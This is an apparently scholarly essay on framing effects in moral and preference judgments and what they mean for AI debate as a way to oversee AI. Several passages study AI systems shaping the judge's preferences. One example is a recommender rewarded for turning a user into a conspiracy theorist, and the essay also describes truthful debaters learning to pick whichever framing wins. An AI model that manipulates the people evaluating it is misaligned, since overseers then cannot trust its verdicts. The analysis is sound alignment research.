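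If this result is right, it is a problem for using reflective equilibrium as the standard for a correct verdict. A person's principles are supposed to help correct their judgments about particular cases. But if the principles depend on which case came first, a judge whose principles and judgments all fit together could have reached a different equilibrium if the cases had come in another order.

However, this result may not be right. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) found no real difference, with 59% of philosophers endorsing the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The second study did find that philosophers' views of another principle, about harming someone face to face, depended on which cases they had read. There is much stronger evidence that order changes people's judgments about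 the cases themselves.

For the 2015 study, the researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), where 4 was neutral. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the trolley's path. Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so diverting the trolley went from slightly good to slightly bad. The rating for Push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when Push came first.

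Philosophers did no better than the other academics on a version of the disease problem either. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Participants then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their answers shifted toward those given to the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that this counts against Mandel's "at least 200" reading, because people who understand the wording that way should do so even when it comes second.

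The researchers also made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but wording and order affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among ethics specialists, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This was a bigger change than among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

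This suggests that educated judges who are told to think carefully may still be susceptible to framing. But the participants reflected alone and typically spent less than two minutes on each problem. They also had to come up with the alternative descriptions themselves, whereas in a debate the opponent could supply them. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers. Some evidence suggests that philosophers are slightly better than other people at resisting a few other kinds of framing.

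### The average effect

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. Each compared a positive description of a moral scenario, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. When separate groups of people saw the two descriptions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium. If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, an effect of this size shifts about 20 people in 100 from one side to the other.

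The true average is probably smaller. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the published literature, and suspiciously many results only just reached statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues filled in 93 hypothetical missing results, the average fell to 0.22, or about 9 people in 100. This correction is an estimate, because nobody knows how many unpublished studies there are or what they found.

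The meta-analysis is also weaker evidence about morality in general than its size suggests, because more than 200 of its roughly 240 effect sizes came from the disease problem or a close variation on it. The effect was almost the same in the variations as in the original, but it was smaller on average across all results other than the original, variations included. This suggests that it is weaker in the few dozen results unrelated to the disease problem. The effect was about as large when no lives were at stake, and students were no more susceptible than other people.

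### Are moral intuitions reliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, has argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. For example, a person might simply see that diverting the trolley is wrong. But if the same person would have called it right had it been worded differently, one of the two judgments must be mistaken, because the wording doesn't change what happens to anyone on the tracks.

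Sinnott-Armstrong argues that moral intuitions need independent support if people form them in circumstances that make the intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this. He holds that intuitions are unreliable wherever they are subject to framing effects, that this is the case in many circumstances, and that people ought to know it. He concludes that in those circumstances nobody is justified in relying on a moral intuition alone.

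Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too strong, because a belief can be subject to an influence that rarely changes it. People trust their eyesight although it sometimes misleads them, so the chance that a judgment would have been different under another frame is what matters. She estimated this chance by subtraction, so if 88% of people agree with a judgment in one condition and 66% in the other, she puts the chance that the frame determined a given person's judgment at 22%.

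Demaree-Cotton applied this method to studies of wording, order and similar changes, leaving out those that asked people what they would choose rather than what was right. Where there was a significant effect, about 80% of judgments on average would have stayed the same. The figures ranged from 60% to 96%, and the lowest came from a study with only 25 people in each condition. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a belief to be justified. Demaree-Cotton thinks 20% may be low enough, at least until someone gives a specific reason for doubt.

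McDonald and colleagues object that her subtraction doesn't give an individual's chance of being swayed. As with the disease problem, the difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers would change. Suppose 57 out of 100 people approve of an act under one description and 42 out of another 100 approve under a second. The difference is 15, but 35 in each 100 might change their answers, 25 from approval to disapproval and 10 the other way.

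Researchers have to show both versions to the same person to count how many people change their judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Such experiments need a baseline, however, because people also change their answers when the frame stays the same. In a 2022 study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, then repeated them in the same order about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of the judgments switched sides. Few of the changes came from people who said they had thought or talked about the dilemmas and changed their minds, and people who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again the following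 week. Many of those who switched may never have had a firm view. So if 20% of people in an experiment change their answers when the wording changes, most of them might have done so anyway. Random changes tend to cancel out between large groups, though, so they can't easily explain a difference in the totals.

The reassuring figure of 80% faces two further objections. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even if they stay on the same side. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that several frames can also act on someone at once, and she knew of no research on how they combine. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, almost half of all judgments would depend on at least one of them. A debate can include many descriptions, examples and comparisons, so a figure for one frame at a time may understate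 the risk.

### Why a small shift can decide a verdict

Demaree-Cotton can be right that most judgments stay the same even if framing often decides which side has the majority. Her table includes two 16-point shifts that illustrate this. In one study, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when Switch came first and 78% when it came second, so a large majority approved either way. The other shift, from 62% to 46% in philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, reversed the majority. Both shifts are consistent with 84% of people not changing their minds.

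Suppose a change of wording raises support for an answer by 15 points, from 7.5 below its average to 7.5 above. The majority changes when, and only when, that average is between 42.5% and 57.5%. Likewise, the individual judges who change sides are those who found the question close, because their lean toward one side was weaker than the wording's push toward the other. They might be only 15 people in a group of 100.

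An average can also hide differences between questions. If framing had no effect on seven out of ten questions and moved the other three by 50 points each, the average shift would be 15 points. This matters for AI debate because people are unlikely to use it on a random sample of questions. They are more likely to ask about questions they find difficult than about whether it is wrong to torture a child, and the difficult questions are also the ones where a small change in framing can change the answer.

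In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) make a related reply to the philosopher Joshua May, who argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. They dispute his estimates and argue that framing effects would be a problem for moral beliefs even if he were right.

### Which moral questions move most

Order affects judgments about some trolley cases much more than others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that it affects only judgments about acts that people normally find acceptable, and only immediately after a case in which they found the proposed act unacceptable. When their five cases ran from most to least acceptable, 32% of people said that the trolley should not be diverted in Switch. When the order was reversed, 68% did. The corresponding figures for Push were 76%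 and 80%. These figures come from a study with 25 people per condition, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The much larger 2015 study found the same asymmetry, although its rating for Push also shifted slightly.

The moral judgments people feel most strongly about also seem to be the most stable from week to week. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's longitudinal study, 8% of answers changed sides in the Transplant case, in which one person has to die so that five others can live, compared with 20% in a dilemma called Gas. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing had little or no effect on strongly held attitudes, such as views about abortion, or on options that were extremely rather than somewhat bad. She therefore expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable than judgments about trolleys, though the used-car experiment suggests that some are not.

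People's judgments about which considerations matter may also be more stable than their judgments about what to do. Dabbagh reports in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that an earlier study found framing did not affect intuitions about whether particular features of a scenario were morally relevant. A judge could then agree that safety and freedom both matter however the question is worded, but still change their mind about which should take priority when the wording changes.

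### Protected values

Some values may resist framing because people refuse to trade them at all. Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias*, call these protected values. A person with a protected value for human life might refuse to use a vaccine that would kill 100 children, even if it would save 1,000.

In *Protected Values*, Tanner and Medin tested whether people with such values are subject to framing effects. They gave 78 undergraduates four environmental scenarios, including one about whether to vaccinate children who were drinking contaminated water. In each, the students chose between acting and doing nothing. One option had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble with the same expected value. The outcomes were described either positively, for example as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. Tanner and Medin then measured protected values by asking the students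 whether people should take each action no matter how small the benefits.

Wording made a large difference among the 21 students with at most one protected value. When acting had a certain outcome, they chose to act 69% of the time under the positive description and 31% under the negative one. When acting was the gamble, they chose it 13% of the time under the positive description and 69% under the negative one. The 31 students with three or four protected values chose to act most of the time under every description. They did so 80% (positive) and 69% (negative) of the time when acting had a certain outcome, and 56% (positive) and 58% (negative) when it was the gamble.

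The study was small. The 21 students with few protected values were divided among four conditions, about five in each, and when Tanner and Medin analyzed the four scenarios separately, the difference was statistically significant in only one. The students also reported their protected values after making their choices, so some may have claimed an absolute duty to act because they had just chosen to act. Tanner and Medin note that they can't tell whether a protected value makes people resist framing on that issue, or whether people with many protected values think differently from others.

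Other research supports the idea that outright refusals are stable. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) found that people disapproved of taboo tradeoffs consistently across several ways of asking, unlike the gamblers who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Even when people had to answer in dollars, they seemed to be expressing an attitude driven mainly by emotion.

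A judge with protected values could still be sensitive to whether an option is described as acting or as leaving things alone. Ritov and Baron found that people with such values were especially biased against harmful acts compared with equally harmful omissions, whereas Tanner and Medin found that they preferred to act. Tanner and Medin suspect that the results differ because the studies set up the choice differently. A debater who can't move such a judge by replacing "saved" with "lost" might therefore have more success by changing which option looks like an intervention.

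Protected values also give a judge little help when each option threatens one. In *Attending to Moral Values*, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues discuss the difference between taboo and tragic tradeoffs. A taboo tradeoff sets something sacred against something ordinary, such as a life against money, and a judge can simply reject it. In a tragic tradeoff, both sides are sacred. A judge who thinks neither a person's safety nor their freedom may ever be sacrificed has no rule for choosing between them, and each debater can truthfully appeal to one.

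The value questions most at risk are therefore close tradeoffs, particularly between values the judge already holds. Unfamiliar options probably add to the risk, since a judge who has never compared them is less likely to have a firm view. The evidence for the effect of unfamiliarity is weaker, because philosophers who knew the trolley problem well were still affected by the order of the cases, including many who believed their opinions were settled. Many families face all of these risks when deciding whether to move a parent into a nursing home. They may never have made such a decision before, and it can set the parent's safety against the parent's wish to stay at home. A debater would probably find it much harder to change their minds about whether to steal the parent's savings.

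## Whether there is a settled preference to uncover

A family might decide to move a parent into a nursing home after one debate, and decide against it after another that gave the same facts in a different order. One of the debates could have misled them only if there was a right answer to miss. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what would make an answer right. Framing seriously undermines a verdict under some of their standards but does little damage under others.

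The endowment effect illustrates the problem. In a mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who already had the mug and were deciding whether to sell it valued it at $7.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

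### A true preference beneath the errors

Many behavioral economists assume that each person has a true preference, and that the psychology of gains and losses distorts it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls their approach preference purification. When someone's choices conflict, the economist works out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treats that as what they really want. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Irving and Askell's right answer is also a purified preference, because it is the answer a person would give without biases and with unlimited time to think.

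Purification works well when there is an independent way to identify the mistake. Infante and colleagues give the example of customers who fail to find the cheapest supplier of identical energy because the tariffs are complicated. Nobody would conclude that these customers prefer to pay more. The people who picked the worse pair of gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment made a similar mistake, since everyone who saw the combined outcomes picked the better pair. If all framing effects were like this, an honest debater could remove them by pointing them out.

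Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to make this correction numerically. They imagine a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and can consult only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The physician fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the patient's decision weights with the real probabilities and removes the extra weight on losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, that would mean changing the weight on losses from 2.25 to 1. The physician then chooses the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected model.

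Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, suggested in his discovered preference hypothesis that people may choose erratically at first but find out what they prefer through practice, feedback and incentives. This account fits the markets that eventually eliminated preference reversals. But in the markets for listening to an unpleasant noise, the effect of the anchor persisted. It should have worn off if the bidders had been discovering what the noise was worth to them.

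Infante and colleagues argue that purification depends on an imaginary "inner rational agent" inside a shell of ordinary human psychology. Economists study the shell in detail but never explain how the agent arrives at consistent preferences. To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula that turns this knowledge into a single ranking, and he still feels Joe's inclination toward whichever is displayed more prominently. If his reasons don't favor either option, following that inclination is not an error.

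Removing every mistake from Joe's reasoning could therefore leave the framing effect intact. SuperReasoner could insist on being consistent and adopt a preference for fruit, but he would have invented that preference rather than found it in Joe.

The argument applies only where reasons don't settle which option to prefer. That seems plausible for cake and fruit, and perhaps for heat and cold, but not for energy tariffs. Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may fail to rank some options, and in a reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), the three economists acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* defends a version of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person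 reasons. This avoids the dubious psychology, but attitudes can often fit together in more than one way. For example, a student could consistently value the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12.

If purification is right, a debate succeeds when the judge picks what they would have picked without errors. To check this, an experimenter must know which choices are errors, and the choices alone don't reveal that. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the same behavior fits both a person who pursues their preferences imperfectly and a person who tries to frustrate them, and that favoring simpler explanations does not rule out the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, and giving more weight to decisions they have thought about longer. This would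 help to identify mistakes about tariffs, which take effort to compare, but it would help less with the mug, because there is hardly anything to work out.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for these methods, which they call regularization. A researcher mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes, without implying that it is the person's true home. A physician could similarly reconcile a patient's answers. A debate verdict could also serve as a workable decision without anyone claiming that it matches a settled preference.

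### Choices that survive every frame

When a person's choices vary with context, no standard of what is good for them can both follow every choice and stay the same in every context. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the main division between approaches to this conflict: some infer what is good for a person from the principle that it should not depend on context, and others from consumer sovereignty, the principle of deferring to the person's own choices.

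Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) keep the choices but count only those that no change of context reverses. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the position of food on a counter, which can affect a choice but which the person evaluating it treats as irrelevant. Let C(X, d) be the options someone would be willing to choose from the set X under condition d. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if and only if

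y ∉ C(X, d) for every X that contains both x and y, and every d.

The person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a judge tends to prefer whichever kind of place they hear about first, and the options are Alaska, Bali, and the same trip to Bali with $50 off.

| Options | Cold places described first | Warm places described first |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, Bali | Alaska | Bali |
| Alaska, discounted Bali | Alaska | Discounted Bali |
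| Bali, discounted Bali | Discounted Bali | Discounted Bali |
| All three | Alaska | Discounted Bali |

The only ranking in the table is that discounted Bali is unambiguously chosen over Bali. Alaska isn't ranked against either version of Bali. The judge can't simply find Alaska and Bali equally good, because the $50 discount would then always lead the judge to choose discounted Bali over Alaska. If two debaters argue over Alaska and Bali, the only correct verdict is that the judge's choices don't settle the question.

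The relation "unambiguously chosen over" may leave some pairs of options unranked, but it can't be circular. If Bali were unambiguously chosen over Alaska, Hawaii over Bali, and Alaska over Hawaii, a judge offered all three could not choose any of them. Since the judge would choose one, at least one of those rankings must be false. So any finite set of options contains at least one option that no other is unambiguously chosen over.

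The main complaint about this standard is that it produces too few rankings. A single reversal removes a ranking, so the more frames researchers try, the fewer rankings survive. Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful" until Bernheim and Rangel add a second step, which discards choices made when the conditions impaired a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. Discarding choices can only add rankings. In the table, discarding the column where cold places come first puts Alaska last, and discarding the other column puts it first. Both introductions are accurate, and nothing about them shows which one impaired the judge, so whoever chose the column to discard would also determine whether Alaska ranked first or last.

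Salant and Rubinstein (2008) use a similar setup, in which a person chooses from a set of options under a frame. But they assume that the person has underlying preferences and that the frame triggers a rule of thumb that interferes with them. If researchers know the rule, they can sometimes learn more from a single choice. For example, if a judge is known to favor the first speaker but sides with the second, the judge probably prefers the second speaker's answer. Infante and colleagues treat this as another search for a hidden preference, so their doubts about purification apply to it too.

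It can also be unclear which conditions are irrelevant. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that decision theory has no ready-made list of which options count as the same. Joe may see himself as choosing between the cake at the front and the apple at the back. If so, moving the food gives him a different choice, and he isn't being inconsistent. In debates, the order of the speakers and the choice between "saved" and "die" are fairly clearly irrelevant. Emphasis frames are harder to classify. A debater who dwells on a parent's risk of falling could be introducing an irrelevant condition or giving a reason to choose the nursing home. Few answers to value questions would survive if researchers treated every argument as irrelevant, but treating every argument as a reason would rule out the possibility that emphasis distorts a verdict.

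Researchers can test this standard without guessing at hidden preferences, but the test can't confirm that a judge has an unambiguous preference. One reversal shows that the judge has none, but however many verdicts match, an untried frame might still reverse them. A judge also can't hear the same debate twice as if for the first time, so experimenters would have to show different frames to different groups of judges. Comparing the groups would miss reversals in opposite directions that cancel out.

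### Preferences built well or badly

A family with no preference about the nursing home before the debate can still form one carefully or carelessly. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), who wanted survey designers to act as architects of people's preferences, proposed borrowing methods from decision analysis. People would break a question into separate objectives, consider how well each option met each objective, and say how much of one objective they would give up for another. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) called for a "building code" for preferences, which would describe common faults in how people construct them and ways to avoid those faults.

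Two families in the same situation could reach opposite verdicts about moving a parent to a nursing home and both be right, provided that each understood the facts, considered what mattered to it and faced the tradeoffs. The approach is attractive because it distinguishes good verdicts from bad ones without assuming that anyone had an answer in advance. These conditions are also fairly practical to measure. A transcript would show whether the debate covered the parent's safety and wish to stay at home, and researchers could use a questionnaire to ask the family how much extra risk of a fall they would accept for another year at home.

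However, framing can influence a judge who follows a careful process. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers were just as sensitive to order when asked to consider both sides. A judge could pass an inspection even if the verdict depended on who spoke first. The code could require judges to reach the same answer under another frame, but then it would include part of Bernheim and Rangel's standard and have the same gaps.

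The person who writes the code also has some influence over the result. If the list of objectives divides safety into falls, medication errors and wandering, but has a single line for the parent's wishes, families may well give safety more weight. Someone could defend this list, or one that divides the objectives differently, as complete.

### Reflective equilibrium and where reflection starts

The strongest support for reflective equilibrium, the standard that Irving and Askell adopt, is that people seem to need this kind of reflection to defend any other standard. Someone who proposes a building code for preferences, or an axiom of rational choice, eventually has to ask whether they still accept it after seeing what it implies. But reflection could lead to different conclusions depending on where it starts.

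Infante and colleagues retell the statistician Leonard Savage's unusually clear account of his own reflections. The economist Maurice Allais had given him two choices between gambles. In the first, he could have $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1) or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2). In the second, he could have an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) or a 10% chance of $2.5 million (Gamble 4). Savage preferred Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. His own theory of rational choice allowed 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, but not 1 and 4.

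To see where he had gone wrong, he rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In both choices, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he decided to ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. He then asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

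Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this reasoning led to the one correct answer. Savage had introduced a third choice and let his feelings about it overrule his feelings about the second. He could instead have started by thinking that a 10% chance is almost as good as an 11% chance, and that $2.5 million is far better than $500,000. That would have confirmed his preference for Gamble 4, and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would have made him just as consistent. Two debaters could use the same table to lead a judge along these two routes without either saying anything false.

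If every route of reflection eventually leads to the same verdict, that verdict is correct. If the routes diverge, either several verdicts are correct or someone has to justify preferring one route, perhaps by appealing to another standard. Nobody can check directly whether the routes converge, because nobody can finish reflecting. Researchers could start similar judges from different cases, give them days to think, and see whether their answers move closer together. Convergence would be encouraging, although it could come from a shared bias. Continued disagreement would also be hard to interpret, since the judges might just need more time.

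### When the AI system changes the preference

These standards were mostly developed for surveys and economic policy. AI systems add a complication, because training can reward a system for changing the preferences by which people evaluate it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a state θ, which the system's actions can alter. Each state has its own reward function R_θ. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy (a way for the system to behave) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

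In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates this at −100 in his natural state and +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that adds up Bob's ratings at each step loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him produces a positive total by the third step. A system that scores every step by Bob's final opinion has a reason to convert him even if there is only one step.

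Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose, and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A debate verdict most resembles the final-opinion objective, because the judge delivers it after both debaters have had a chance to influence the judge's views. Using the judge's opinion from before the debate would remove the incentive to influence the judge, but it would also ignore anything the judge learned. Irving and Askell's standard is closest to what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, in which designers pick one state of the person, such as being without biases, and use the person's preferences in that state to evaluate everything. The designers then have to defend their choice of state.

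We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence was legitimate. If Bob dreaded exercise now but would love it after a month of encouragement, his ratings could follow the same pattern, and many people would approve of the encouragement. Recording a judge's opinions before and after a debate therefore shows how much they changed, but not whether the debaters taught or manipulated the judge.

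To avoid deciding which influence is legitimate, Carroll and colleagues propose a condition called unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward from policy π, as evaluated in state θ. The policy passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's relation, with states of the person in place of ancillary conditions, and it also has gaps. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. A debate verdict would have to be at least as good as inaction in the eyes of the judge beforehand and of every judge the debaters could turn them into. Testing that would be hard, since experimenters see only a few of those states. And inaction isn't neutral in a debate about a nursing home, because it leaves the parent at home, which is what one of the debaters is arguing for.

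Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the target. They regard a preference as a thin summary of richer values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where possible, then decides. The weighing can fail. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. People are usually willing to make tradeoffs in narrower matters such as groceries and travel planning, so the vacation debate may be an easy case.

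"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than match people's preferences. A correct verdict would then be one that a good assistant could defend, and sometimes it would report that two values conflict and the person has not yet decided between them. Reviewers could compare verdicts with the agreed standards, although framing could also affect the negotiations that produce those standards. A more immediate option is for experimenters to record each step in reaching a verdict. When a family is considering a nursing home, for example, this could show whether a frame had changed how safe they thought the home was, or only how much they cared about safety.

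In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) list debate among the methods that treat human objectives as fixed. They argue that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences, so designers should govern how preferences develop instead of trying to avoid all influence. They propose five constraints. A system should not increase conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The person should endorse the outcome when looking back. The system should not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly, and it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

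For a debate, the correct verdict would be whatever the judge reached within these limits. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure them, but give some sketches. To limit influence, they compare a person's average expected preferences at each time t under the system's policy with those under a baseline, and call the distance between them Δ(t). The system must satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t,

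where B limits the total change and δ_max limits each step. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. For a debate, researchers might use judges who read the same facts without hearing any arguments.

Because Δ compares averages, it could miss the kind of influence that framing produces. If the order of the speakers pushed half of the judges toward Alaska and the other half equally far toward Bali, the average would not change, even though the order had determined every verdict. The requirement that people endorse the outcome later is weak because it relies on preferences the debaters have already influenced. The constraint on beliefs covers only factual errors, so two truthful debaters could satisfy it and still change how much the judge cares about each fact.

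## Why two truthful debaters can still shape the verdict

AI debate relies on each debater to expose the other's false statements. But if the judge's preference depends on how the debaters describe the options, a debater can gain an advantage without making any false statement for the opponent to expose.

### The verdict as a function

In Irving and colleagues' formula, the judge H responds to the debaters' statements. These contain facts, but they also have a wording and an order, any of which could affect the verdict. To separate them, suppose that both debaters are truthful and that the judge ends up knowing every relevant fact. The verdict is then

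J(q, d, o, r),

where q is the question along with the facts, d is the description of the options, o is the order in which options and arguments appear, and r is the reference point from which the judge counts gains and losses. These overlap somewhat, since words like "saved" and "die" also set a reference point.

The case for debate needs the last three not to matter. That is,

J(q, d, o, r) = J(q, d′, o′, r′)

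for any two accurate and equivalent descriptions, any two orders and any two reference points. If this holds, the verdict depends only on q, and debaters who have established the facts have no other way to influence it. Judges come close to this on some factual questions, such as whether a number is prime, but often not on value questions.

This would be less of a worry if nobody were choosing the wording in order to win, but debaters do exactly that. The argument goes as follows:

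1. On some value questions, the verdict changes with the description, the order or the reference point, even though the facts stay the same.
2. Each debater chooses its own descriptions, and training rewards it only for winning.
3. Each debater therefore learns to use whichever accurate description favors its answer.
4. Since both descriptions are accurate, neither debater can show that the other's is false.
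5. The verdict then depends on which description the judge adopts, and a different but equally truthful debate could have reversed it.

The first step is based on the experiments with human participants, and the second follows from the rules of the game. The fourth step is the most damaging because debate relies on refutation.

### An illustration with 600 lives

The disease problem can be turned into a debate. This illustration is calculated from the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to money gambles, not taken from an experiment. Option A saves 200 of 600 people for certain. Option B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The judge values outcomes with an exponent of 0.88 and a loss factor of 2.25, and weights them by their stated probabilities.

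| Description | Value of A | Value of B | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | A |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | −⅔ × 2.25 × 600^0.88 ≈ −418 | B |

If the debaters use the same description, it determines the winner. If they use different ones, let p be the probability that the judge adopts the one used by A's debater. The chance that A wins is then:

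| | B's debater speaks of lives saved | B's debater speaks of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **A's debater speaks of lives saved** | 1 | p |
| **A's debater speaks of deaths** | 1 − p | 0 |

A's debater never does worse by speaking of lives saved, and B's never does worse by speaking of deaths, whatever the other debater does. So A's debater always speaks of gains, B's always speaks of losses, and A wins with probability p. That probability doesn't depend on which program is better, but it might depend on who spoke first, who gave the more vivid account, or how the judge was already thinking about the disease.

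The debaters also choose which answer to defend. Suppose Alice speaks first and can argue for either program, and Bob then argues for the other. If the judge sticks with the first description, Alice can win with A by speaking of lives saved or with B by speaking of deaths, so in Irving and colleagues' terms she has a winning statement for both answers. If the judge switches to the latest description, Bob can beat either opening, so she has no winning statement for either answer. In both cases, whether Alice wins is no evidence about the programs.

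How much harm this does depends on how close the options are. If we change the number of people A saves for certain and keep the same formula, a judge thinking about lives saved would choose A if it saved at least 173 people, while a judge thinking about deaths would choose it only if it saved at least 222. The description therefore decides the verdict when A saves between 173 and 221 people. Outside that range, both descriptions lead to the same choice.

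If every life counts equally, B is worth 200 lives on average, so the worst mistake framing could cause is choosing a certain 173 over an average of 200. A defender of debate could find this limit reassuring, but 27 lives is a lot to lose because of a choice of words. The calculation also assumes that lives should simply be added up, which is a value judgment the judge may not share.

### Why there is nothing to refute

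In a factual dispute, the debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement until it is about a fact the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step and end up disagreeing about which version of a code library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

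Lies are also hard to maintain because they have to fit everything else the judge learns. In the hidden-photograph game, Irving and colleagues imagine Alice saying truthfully that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain why there is no green there, and eventually Alice can reveal a pixel that proves him wrong.

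Two debaters can describe the same outcome differently without either saying anything false. If 600 people are at risk, "400 people will die" and "200 people will live" are equally accurate. If the debaters tried to narrow their disagreement, they would agree about the number of people, the probabilities and every possible outcome, but still disagree about which program is better. The judge's answer to that question depends on how the debaters describe the outcomes.

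Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin is never revealed. In the disease debate, by contrast, everyone knows the facts, and the debaters are arguing about which option is better.

Debate's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, could therefore be true and still not help here. Irving and colleagues hope that the debaters will compete to tell the truth in the most convincing way, and will do so by finding subtle arguments rather than through "misleading salesmanship." They suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behavior when the other side exposes it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. In the disease debate, each debater could correctly accuse the other of choosing words that favor its own side. If the judge punished both equally, neither would gain an advantage, and the judge would still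 have to choose a program.

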